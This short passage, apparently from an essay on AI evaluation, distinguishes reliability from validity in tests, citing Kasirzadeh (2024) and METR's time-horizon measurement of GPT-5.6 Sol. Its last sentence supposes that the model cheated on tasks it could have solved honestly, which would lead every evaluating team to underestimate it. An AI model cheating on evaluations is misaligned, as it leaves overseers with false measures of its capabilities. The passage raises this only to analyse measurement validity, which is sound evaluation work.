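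Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, distinguishes reliability from validity, and an evidence grade for AI tests ought to cover both. A test is reliable if different evaluators get consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. If ten teams applied METR's usual rule to GPT-5.6 Sol and all got about 11 hours, the result would be reliable. But if the model cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly, all ten teams would have underestimated it.
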